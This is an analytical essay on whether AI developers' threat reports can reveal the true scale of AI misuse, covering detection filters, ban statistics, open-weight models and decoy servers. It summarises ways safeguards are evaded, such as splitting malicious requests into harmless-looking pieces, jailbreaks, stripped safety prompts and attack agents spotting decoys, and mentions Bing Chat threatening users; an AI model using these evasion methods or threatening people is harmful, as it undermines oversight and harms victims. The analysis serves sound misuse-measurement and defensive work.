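# Whether AI developers' threat reports can measure the true scale of AI misuse

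## What threat reports count, and what the scale of misuse means

In a threat report, an AI developer describes misuse of its own models that it found and stopped. The misuse can be anything the developer forbids, such as hacking, fraud, covert propaganda or surveillance. The report is usually a set of case studies, each about one operation or actor. The scale of misuse is the total amount of malicious AI use in a period, on all models, whether or not anyone noticed it. Readers have to infer that total largely from these case studies, because threat reports make up much of the public evidence on AI misuse.

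OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began its series of threat reports on 14 February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). It judged that its models gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities". Microsoft also worked on that disclosure. SecureWorld (2024), a security news site, counted five actors, with ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. In May 2024, OpenAI published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), about attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, began its own series in March 2025 and published again that August and November. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September 2026, covers cases from nine months in seven areas of harm. Google also publishes threat reports.

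The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes ten cases under the same four headings: the actor, the behavior, the completions (what the model produced) and the impact. One case, named High Five, involved accounts linked to a marketing company in the Philippines. The users had ChatGPT analyze posts about Philippine politics, write very short comments that mostly praised the president or attacked the vice-president, and draft sales pitches for the campaign itself. OpenAI's investigators traced thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook and found none with more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. They placed the operation in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far their content spreads. Anthropic's entries contain similar information, often with lists of domains and network addresses so that other defenders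 can recognize the same actor.

In that June edition, OpenAI wrote that it "is only one part of the world of AI" and welcomed the reports from Google and Anthropic for giving a fuller picture. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) had already described actors who apparently used, or tried to use, models from both OpenAI and another American lab. By the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI was finding such actors increasingly often.

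### Operations, harm and uplift

The "scale" of misuse can mean the number of malicious operations, the harm they did, or how much AI helped them. One can rise while another falls, so anyone who claims that misuse is growing needs to specify which one.

A count of operations gives the same weight to a comment campaign that almost nobody read and to the theft of millions of records. Harm is closer to what most people care about, but much of it happens where the AI company cannot see it. Anthropic acknowledges that it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live. For many scams, the only measure of harm in a threat report comes from the scammers themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. Messages that the scammers pasted into ChatGPT suggested that they were working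 on hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

Uplift is the extra harm an actor could do with AI compared with without it. Anthropic uses roughly this definition and looks at speed, scale and depth. Suppose a gang steals $100,000 a month without AI and $130,000 with it. The monthly harm with AI is $130,000 and the uplift is $30,000, but the gang counts as one operation with or without AI. If an actor could not have attempted the crime without AI, all of the harm is uplift.

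Nobody can observe how an operation would have gone without AI, so uplift estimates rest on judgment. Occasionally a case allows something close to a comparison. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. The model refused, but about two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked the model to polish it. ChatGPT gave the campaign almost no uplift, though the wider effort also used Chinese models on its own machines. By contrast, Anthropic described a lone French-speaking hacktivist who ran Claude on stolen access keys and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic judged that a year earlier such a campaign would have required many skilled operators. A count of operations includes each of these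 cases once, despite the difference in uplift.

### One operation, several counts

Even the number of operations depends on what one counts. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, attackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to the security firm Gambit Security, cited in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government…* (2026).

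That one operation had nine victims if we count agencies, and millions if we count the people whose records the attackers took. Live Science described a small group of attackers, while Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* (2026) described a single hacker, so the number of actors is unsettled. Anthropic told reporters that it had banned all the accounts involved. OpenAI also banned accounts, but according to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), it said its tools had refused the hacker's requests, which seems to conflict with Gambit's account. A reader who added the two companies' case studies together would count the operation twice if both wrote it up, but only once if OpenAI left it out because its models had refused. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that keeps a public monitor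 of AI incidents, covered the whole campaign in one entry, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026).

There is no fixed ratio of accounts to operations. Anthropic found one man in Bangladesh rotating through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. It also found a single account behind about 70 fabricated news sites, and it combined three accounts at three Iranian institutions into one case study. In the Takaichi case, the user of a single ChatGPT account described an operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media profiles. A single break-in can also have many victims. After breaking into one software provider, criminals extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

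Republication can also inflate counts, though this is a smaller problem. OpenAI included one campaign in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) and then published it on a separate web page, *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), so anyone tallying both would count it twice.

### From misuse to publication

Take the operation as the unit, then, and assume that someone has removed the duplicates. An operation still has to pass several filters before a reader hears of it:

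**published cases = all operations × share on reporting companies' services × share detected × share investigated well enough to describe × share published**

Each share is a fraction of what passed the previous filter. The share detected, or detection rate, is the fraction of misuse on a service that its provider notices. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Low misuse | Medium misuse | High misuse |
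|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share on reporting companies' services | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Share detected | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Share investigated well enough to describe | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Share published | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Published cases** | **20** | **20** | **20** |

In the medium column, 4,000 of the 10,000 operations take place on services whose owners publish threat reports. Those companies notice 1,000 of them, investigate 200 well enough to describe, and publish 20. The other columns also end at 20, although total misuse differs between them by a factor of 100. A reader would have to multiply the published cases by 50, 500 or 5,000 to get the total, and can't tell from the 20 cases which multiplier is right.

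If the detection rate in the medium column doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, the companies notice 2,000 operations, investigate 400 and publish 40. The number of published cases doubles even though misuse stays at 10,000. If misuse had halved at the same time, the number of published cases would have stayed at 20 and would not have shown the improvement.

The detection rate probably changes over time. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that every operation it disrupts helps it refine its defenses, and Anthropic builds new detectors from the cases it investigates. The other shares change too. When an actor switches to an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own hardware where the developer can't see it, the operation drops out at the first filter. The last share may depend mostly on how many cases fit in a document. OpenAI's June 2025 edition had ten cases and its February 2026 edition had seven,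 but that doesn't mean misuse fell by 30%.

The formula simplifies by applying a single detection rate to all misuse. A clumsy scammer who pastes victims' messages into a chatbot will not have the same chance of getting caught as an intelligence service that spreads its work over several providers. The published cases are therefore a small, skewed sample.

### The dark figure

Criminologists faced this problem long before AI companies did. *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) defines the dark figure as events that count as crimes by some criterion but never enter the statistics of the agency that supplies the data. It describes a dispute between "realists", who wanted figures that captured as much real crime as possible, and "institutionalists", who held that crime has a valid meaning only through society's organized response to it. The paper concludes that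 which events a new method reveals or misses matters more than how many it reveals.

This also applies fairly well to threat reports. If a company gets better at detecting phishing emails, phishing will take up more of its next report, whatever is happening in other kinds of misuse. The institutionalists also have a point, because what counts as misuse depends partly on a company's rules. For example, Anthropic's list of harm areas includes distillation (using one model's answers to train another), which few police forces would record as a crime.

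*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies the idea to what AI developers disclose, though it covers misconduct by AI agents themselves and excludes misuse directed by humans. Nearly all the incidents it collects lacked a denominator. The exception came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found unauthorized actions in ten of 122 test runs. A threat report gives a count of misuse cases without the total number of uses they came from.

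In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) make the fullest attempt to deal with the missing denominator. They argue that a raw count of incidents mixes at least three things: how readily people observe and report incidents, how much AI use there is in which the harm could occur (exposure), and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. Any of the three could raise the count, so they estimate harm and exposure separately and then compare the trends.

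Their main worked example concerns accidental harm. They estimated how many conversations American users had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. These harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. All conversations on the subject rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from roughly 60% to 33% even as total harm grew. The figures are rough and extend OpenAI's data to every other chatbot. But they could make the estimate only because OpenAI had published the share of its weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning.

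They use recorded incidents as a lower bound, since the true harm cannot be smaller than what is already on record. Twenty distinct and correctly described case studies establish that at least twenty operations took place. But a lower bound may show very little of the true scale. In the same example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news stories, had two matching incidents for 2024, compared with an estimated 2.4 million conversations.

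For estimates above the floor, Mengesha and colleagues prefer direct measurement, then a combination of partial sources, then a range supplied by experts. They abstain if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. They treat abstention as a finding that the evidence cannot support even an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The researchers soon found deliberate harms too hard to estimate, because attackers do not announce themselves and failed attacks mostly go unreported. For AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, they had breach statistics from the telecoms company Verizon. Verizon also had data from Anthropic on 793 actors who had broken Anthropic's rules within a year. Recorded breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300 between two successive years, while those at large firms fell from 117 to 50, which the researchers attributed to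 noise and changes in who supplied the data. No source separated out the breaches that involved AI or gave the number of attempted attacks, so the researchers did not give an estimate.

They reached the same conclusion about investment scams that use deepfakes, meaning AI-made video, images or voices. According to one estimate based on survey data collected between 2005 and 2017, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that still holds, there are about twenty victims for every one who complains, but the estimate doesn't measure how many of the scams used AI.

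In their view, trends partly avoid this problem, because a bias that stays constant cancels when one year is compared with the next. Threat reports do not meet that condition well while companies keep improving their detectors. Totals are also hard to estimate. The invented columns in the table above range from 1,000 to 100,000 operations, a factor of 100, which is the threshold for the abstention rule. Slightly more extreme shares would cross it.

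## How companies detect, select and publish their own cases

The later shares in that formula depend on how a company detects misuse, which leads its staff investigate and which cases it publishes. A biological case in Anthropic's September 2026 report went through all three steps. In May, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can help vaccine developers, so the request proved little by itself, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's staff investigated and traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted governments and other AI labs, but the operator returned within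 days. The published case study does not name the institute or the country.

### From a flag to an investigation

The filters are Claude models. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), each "classifier" looks for one type of violation, and several can run during the same conversation. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material and accepts reports from users.

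A classifier works best on misuse that looks bad in a single exchange. An app studio in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model read like ordinary role-play, and neither the deception nor the money was visible in any one conversation. A Russian buyer of restricted goods asked for price quotes and tender documents, which look ordinary individually. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards did worse when the developer split the work into small pieces. Detected cases probably underrepresent these kinds of misuse.

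Other leads come from people's tips, which are more likely to expose actors whom somebody is already watching. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. Another tip, from OpenAI, led it to a campaign in Kenya.

A company's own searches also affect which cases it reports. Anthropic presents conventional weapons as a new category since its November 2025 report, but several of those cases came from investigations it had opened into weapons development. The category may be new because weapons engineers started using Claude or because Anthropic started looking for them.

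Investigators then need enough evidence to describe the actor, so careless actors are more likely to appear in reports. The people behind three Iranian propaganda accounts hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but told Claude where they worked. A French-speaking data thief exposed the address of their own server. If these actors had been more careful, Anthropic might have banned their accounts without writing up their cases. Anthropic similarly regards open malice in biology-related use as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated.

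### Choosing what to publish

Anthropic warns that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones.

Published cases can prove that a kind of misuse happens. A single Claude subscriber, probably a consultant, used the model to build a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The case shows that one person can do this with AI, but not how many others have done the same.

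Selection can also distort the trends that Anthropic draws from its cases. In most of its cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack directly instead of just giving advice. That could partly be an effect of how Anthropic picked the cases, because a highly automated attack is more novel than someone asking a chatbot to fix their malware, and so is more likely to get into the report.

Anthropic comes closer to measuring frequency in one review, which covered 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm as well as benefit. Reading only the five biological case studies would give a more alarming impression of the mix.

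### What the ban totals include

Anthropic publishes half-yearly enforcement figures on a web page called the Transparency Hub. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for July–December 2024 and 690,000 for January–June 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), then 1.45 million for July–December 2025 and 11.4 million for January–June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
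|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The September 2026 report contains a little over 40 case studies, but most of the gap between that number and the 11.4 million banned accounts can't be read as hidden malicious operations. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage policy or terms of service, or for connecting from countries it doesn't serve. The hub doesn't split the total by cause, so it can include both a ransomware gang and a student in an unsupported country who wants help with homework. The list of grounds has also grown since the August 2025 edition of the hub, which mentioned only the usage policy.

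Accounts are also easy to create. Resellers who offer Claude in countries such as China register thousands of them with false identities and stolen cards. Anthropic tied 5,380 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese AI company Moonshot alone, so banning that one network adds thousands to the total number of banned accounts. The nearly eightfold rise in bans in early 2026 could come from more resale, stricter enforcement, a larger user base, more malicious use, or any combination of these.

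Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and the number of mistaken bans may be higher because many people never appeal. The error rate for all bans can't be estimated from appeals, because people who appeal are probably more likely to be innocent than those who don't. A fraudster with many spare accounts, for example, has little reason to contest one ban.

For example, a new detector added to the hub's child-safety count. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic matched uploads against known abuse images. A year later it also had a classifier for abuse images that were not in any database, which produced 2,018 of its 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for such material.

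### Base rates and random samples

Even a total limited to suspected malicious use would be hard to interpret, because malicious accounts are probably rare and false alarms could outnumber correct flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a service's million accounts are malicious. A detector that catches 80% of them flags 80. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 accounts, it adds about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 7% of the flagged accounts would then be malicious.

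If the number of malicious accounts then doubled to 200, the detector would catch 160 of them, and total flags would rise by only 7%, from about 1,080 to 1,160. Human reviewers can throw out the false alarms, but even before the doubling they would have to check about 12 innocent accounts for each malicious one.

In principle, a company can correct for this without reviewing anything, if it knows how often its detector errs:

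**true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)**

In the example, this is (0.00108 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001), or about 1 in 10,000. But the result is very sensitive to the assumed false alarm rate. If the company believed the rate was 0.09% when it was really 0.1%, it would estimate more than 2 malicious accounts in 10,000, over twice the true rate.

Grading a random sample is more direct. The company picks accounts at random, whether or not a detector has flagged them, and trained reviewers check each one. The share they judge malicious is an estimate of how common malicious accounts are on that service.

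Because malicious accounts are rare, a sample of 10,000 accounts would contain only one on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. A company can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling flagged accounts heavily and the rest lightly, then weighting the results to match the whole service. But the detector in the example missed 20 malicious accounts among about 999,000 unflagged ones, so reviewers would have to check around 50,000 unflagged accounts to find one. They would also overlook people who disguise their purpose well. Sampling therefore suits common kinds of misuse much better than rare and dangerous ones.

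Anthropic's hub gives counts of bans, appeals and reports, but no estimate of how common malicious use is. OpenAI has published this kind of estimate for a different problem. Its figure, which Mengesha and colleagues relied on, is the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning.

### The study of 832 accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) falls between a total and a set of case studies. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein summarized each account's activity and matched the summary against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of the techniques hackers use. This produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account. Each observation is a technique found in an account's activity, not an attack or a victim.

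The activity in these accounts looks less serious than in the September 2026 case studies, and was mostly preparation. About two thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered.

Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts because Anthropic had enough detail about their activity to map it onto the catalog, so they are not a random sample even of the accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking. The sample probably leans toward heavy users, because someone who works on an intrusion for weeks gives an analyst much more to map than someone who asks for one phishing email and leaves.

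Each account also got a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up how threatening the actor seemed, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. An account can therefore score fairly high without any known victim. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude from this that more actors are using AI for cyber operations and that their actions carry higher risk.

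The rise in the share of accounts at medium risk or above doesn't show that their number rose. If 600 of the 832 accounts came from the first half of the period and 232 from the second, the number at medium risk or above would have fallen from about 200 to 130. That split is invented, but it is compatible with the published percentages. A rise in the raw number of accounts wouldn't be conclusive either, since exposure and the detection rate could have risen too.

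The claim about higher risk has better support. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they also point to a change in the accounts' behavior. Searching for user accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing malware and other tools fell by 12%. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, so the increase doesn't seem to come only from fuller records.

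Still, the same pattern would appear if Anthropic had become better at detecting live break-ins. The risk score itself draws on Anthropic's classifiers, so changing them could affect both which accounts entered the study and how they scored. Anthropic could test this by running one unchanged detector over both halves and publishing the number of confirmed cases per million active accounts. For now, the study is decent evidence that the hackers Anthropic caught and documented had become more dangerous, but weak evidence that there were more of them.

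### Reasons to publish and reasons to stay quiet

Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* defends threat reports but still calls them marketing. Companies use them to tell customers that they caught the attackers and improved their safeguards, and to tell policymakers that the industry can regulate itself. The reports can also support a particular policy, as when Anthropic used its biological cases to argue that the only safe way to offer advanced biology capabilities is through programs for trusted users.

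Companies also have reasons to keep a case quiet. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, and Casper and colleagues attribute this to public relations. They warn that policymakers who rely only on the available evidence will neglect whatever companies don't disclose.

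Bing Chat's threats were misbehavior by a model rather than misuse by a person, but a company whose model helped a criminal for months has much the same reason to stay silent. Publishing the case could embarrass the company and give victims grounds to sue, and the details can also show other attackers what works.

The most attractive case for a company to publish is one in which it stopped a frightening attacker. Anthropic also publishes less flattering cases. It admits that Claude complied with one Chinese surveillance operation across many sessions without any safeguard intervening, and that the dating-app personas almost never broke character. The incentives probably make published cases more dramatic than average and also keep many cases unpublished, so they don't bias estimates of total misuse in a predictable direction.

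### The dispute over the November 2025 report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) drew the sharpest public argument about how companies report their own cases. Anthropic said hackers had used Claude to run much of a campaign against about 30 organizations, and it linked the hackers with high confidence to the Chinese state.

Several security researchers objected that they couldn't check or use the findings. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Kevin Beaumont complained that the report had no indicators of compromise (the network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that let defenders recognize an attack). He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and already detectable. A researcher who goes by djnn, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack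 paper mounts*, asked what tools the hackers had used, what they had stolen and who was at risk. The Stack pointed out that a month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators for a suspected Chinese group it believed was using language models.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, where the model had hallucinated, and how often humans had to intervene. Those answers would be more useful for estimating uplift than a list of network addresses.

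Other critics doubted Anthropic's account or its motive. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that regulators would wipe out open-source models. LeCun wasn't neutral, since Meta had released such models itself. Even if Anthropic did have a self-interested motive, that wouldn't make its findings false.

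Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and co-wrote the study of 832 accounts, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners. Klein said that humans had done the hardest part, building the framework around Claude, and had reviewed its results. He estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten without AI.

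Forrester replied to the critics that the public would have no such evidence without these reports, because only the model providers can see this activity. That is a good reason to want the reports, but it also means outsiders have to take the provider's word for what is in its logs.

The September 2026 report partly addresses the criticism. Anthropic published technical indicators for many of the cases, and outside evidence supports one of them. In that case, Anthropic described Russian spies who broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to malware. Microsoft (2026) had published its own findings on the same method in July, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Both companies linked the activity to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Some small details also match. For example, Anthropic lists malware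 named CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found malware that posed as a "Cloud Sync Service".

Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so the two accounts aren't fully independent. ReliaQuest, a security firm, had reported part of the campaign a week before Microsoft did.

Microsoft also concluded that AI had supported a significant portion of the operations. For one data-stealing program, its published evidence was that the neat, heavily commented code looked as if AI might have helped write it. That is much weaker than Anthropic's account, in which AI agents automatically rebuilt the malware each time a security product detected it. Microsoft's findings make it very likely that the attacks happened roughly as Anthropic described, but the details of what Claude did still rest on Anthropic's logs. Microsoft could make even this partial check because the spies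 left malware on computers it could examine. A romance scammer who only sends messages leaves much less for outside investigators to find.

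## Misuse that no AI company can see

Anthropic and OpenAI can write case studies because their models run on servers where staff can look up what a user asked and what the model answered. But offenders can use AI in ways that leave these companies with a misleading or partial record, or none at all.

### From full logs to no logs

A provider sees the most when someone jailbreaks a hosted model, which means getting it to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The provider's logs contain the whole conversation, but a classifier or a person still has to recognize it as misuse. Many offenders don't need a jailbreak. In October 2025, OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who, when openly malicious requests were refused, asked for pieces of code that also have innocent uses. The developer probably assembled them into malware elsewhere, but OpenAI couldn't verify anything that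 happened off its platform.

When someone uses a stolen access key, the log is just as full, but it is under the victim's name. The provider sees a paying customer whose usage has changed, and if it bans the account, it punishes the victim. Stolen or resold access seems to be in demand. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found an active trade in chatbot accounts on criminal forums, though some sellers were scamming their buyers.

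Thieves can also reach hosted models through somebody else's server. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, can pass requests on to models in the cloud. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up decoy Ollama servers, which received more than 9,000 requests that named cloud models. On a real server, such requests could have run up the owner's bill, and the cloud company might have thought they came from the owner.

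If an offender splits an operation across several companies' models, each company sees only part of it. One Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. A Chinese-language phishing group asked ChatGPT how it could automate more of its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether the group went ahead. OpenAI could link an operation it stopped in 2024 to one that Anthropic stopped in 2025 only because Anthropic had published the details.

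When someone runs an open-weight model on a rented server, the developer gets no logs. The hosting company knows who pays for the server, or at least the name they gave, and can switch it off after a complaint. But it doesn't normally inspect what its customers' software processes. If the model runs on the offender's own machine, nobody else has a record of the prompts. Others can notice the misuse only when its results reach a victim or the offender talks about it.

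### What a scan of the internet can find

Outsiders can detect some computers running open-weight models because their owners have left them open to the internet, perhaps by accident. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in early 2026, reports that security researchers and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 such hosts running Ollama in 130 countries over 293 days. At least 201 of them had prompts that removed the model's safety instructions.

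The total covers the whole period and is much higher than the number online at any one time. The scan picked up 36% of the hosts only once, and about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the observations. Elzer and colleagues report a similar figure from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, which listed nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers.

Even the core of 23,000 measures reachable capacity, not misuse, because the scan recorded which models the hosts offered but not what anyone used them for. Someone may remove the safety instructions just to write violent fiction, and a fraud gang can produce polite sales emails without removing them. The figure of 201 is also a lower bound, because the researchers could read only the prompts that hosts revealed. The scan also misses private machines. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and offenders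 have more reason than most people to keep that setting.

The decoy servers give a rough idea of what strangers do with exposed machines. Elzer and colleagues ran four of them for 84 days in the summer of 2026 and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% were only requests for the server's software version or list of models. Another 56,063 were attempts to use a model, mostly for simple tests such as multiplying two numbers. Only 19 prompts were toxic, such as a request for a methamphetamine recipe.

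Real servers may attract more misuse than the decoys recorded. The decoys gave canned answers instead of running a language model, so anyone who wanted a thousand scam messages would soon have left. A request for an ordinary-looking email also wouldn't have counted as toxic. But some visitors were clearly looking for models that don't refuse, since the decoys received 501 requests to download versions modified not to.

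### The argument that visibility will shrink

The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that company logs will become less informative about AI-driven hacking. It argues that attackers will probably leave hosted models if open-weight models offer similar value for money, if safeguards on hosted models become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best model.

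AI companies' visibility into misuse will shrink substantially only if open-weight models are good enough for the task and offenders also have a reason to switch to them. Strict safeguards on hosted models won't make an attacker switch if no open-weight model can do the task. Even an attacker who could manage with a weaker model has no reason to give up a convenient hosted one that still works.

Open-weight models are now close behind the leading closed models in general ability. Epoch AI, a research group, puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months on its combined index of capabilities. The lag looks longer on tests with secret questions, which developers can't train on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on these private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

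Open-weight models have been far behind the leading US models at hacking. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. According to The Decoder, a news site, it set a new high for open-weight models on offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading US models, and its safeguards didn't block the work. The Decoder also reported that Kimi K3 had scored close to those US models on popular benchmarks, so similar benchmark scores don't guarantee similar hacking ability.

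An open-weight model can still be useful to attackers without matching the best hosted ones. An October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000. The first condition therefore holds for some hacking tasks, and probably for most writing and translation. Hardware is still an obstacle. The most common models in the SentinelLABS scan had 8 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest open-weight models have. Offenders who want the strongest ones will often have to rent servers.

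The evidence that safeguards drive offenders away is mixed. Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 forum threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later added data up to July 2026. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Users began discussing open-weight models they could run offline instead, but found these slower and much less useful.

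In January 2026, forum users began adopting Claude on a large scale, as legitimate programmers were doing. The forum users mostly wanted help with ordinary programming, which safeguards rarely block. Safeguards pushed some people toward open-weight models, but the biggest recent shift on these forums was toward a hosted model. This could change. The essay describes the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as extremely restrictive, and the forum data end only a few weeks after its release.

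The third condition, that most crime doesn't need the best model, has good support. On the forums, people used AI mainly for romance scams, social media bots and web pages mass-produced to earn advertising money. These schemes depend more on volume than on technical skill, and even the hackers relied mostly on ready-made scripts. But although the people behind such schemes could move to open-weight models most easily, they also have the least reason to, because many of their requests look harmless.

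Safeguards get in the way of skilled attackers more often, but these attackers also lose more by giving up the best models. The essay accepts that they may stay with hosted models that are clearly better, as the Russian spies in Anthropic's hotel Wi-Fi case did. But they could use a hosted model only for the hardest steps and do everything else where no AI company can see it. They could also make up for a weaker model by running it for longer or building better software around it.

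There is little sign so far of a mass move away from hosted models, at least among people who post on open forums. If one happened, companies could detect fewer cases even as misuse rose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that offenders run 10,000 operations in one year, 60% of them on monitored services, and that companies notice a quarter of those, or 1,500. The next year offenders run 15,000 operations, but only 30% are on monitored services. At the same detection rate, companies notice 1,125, a quarter fewer than the year before, although misuse has risen by half.

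### Evidence that doesn't depend on company logs

After a break-in, investigators can look for signs of AI in whatever the attacker left behind. Some malware, such as LAMEHUG, contains direct evidence because it queries a language model during an attack to generate new code. Inhumanly fast activity in the victim's system logs is another clue. But attackers can hide or fake these signs, and many incidents never get an investigation thorough enough to find them. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement.

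Some of the clearest findings came from attackers' own files. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the security firm Palo Alto Networks identified DeepSeek as the model behind one campaign because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs. Gambit Security, which investigated the Mexican government breaches, recovered a hacker's instructions to Claude Code from the hacker's private servers. Such evidence probably underrepresents careful attackers, much as AI companies' own case studies do.

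To identify models without relying on such mistakes, Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that release fake credentials only after an AI agent supplies some text, such as a note explaining a change to the system. The agent often names its model when asked. If it doesn't give a usable name, its wording can still identify the model, because models write the same note differently. In tests with 15 candidate models, two of these decoys identified the right one 90% to 92% of the time. Agents instructed to give a false name still left useful clues in their writing.

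With enough of these decoys, defenders could estimate what share of AI-run attacks use open-weight models, which no company can work out from its own logs. But the tests used agents that the researchers ran themselves, and real attackers may avoid decoys. In one experiment the paper cites, an attack agent recognized open-source decoys 97% of the time when its prompt contained specific clues, compared with 19% without them. Decoys also can't catch someone who uses a chatbot to write scam messages.

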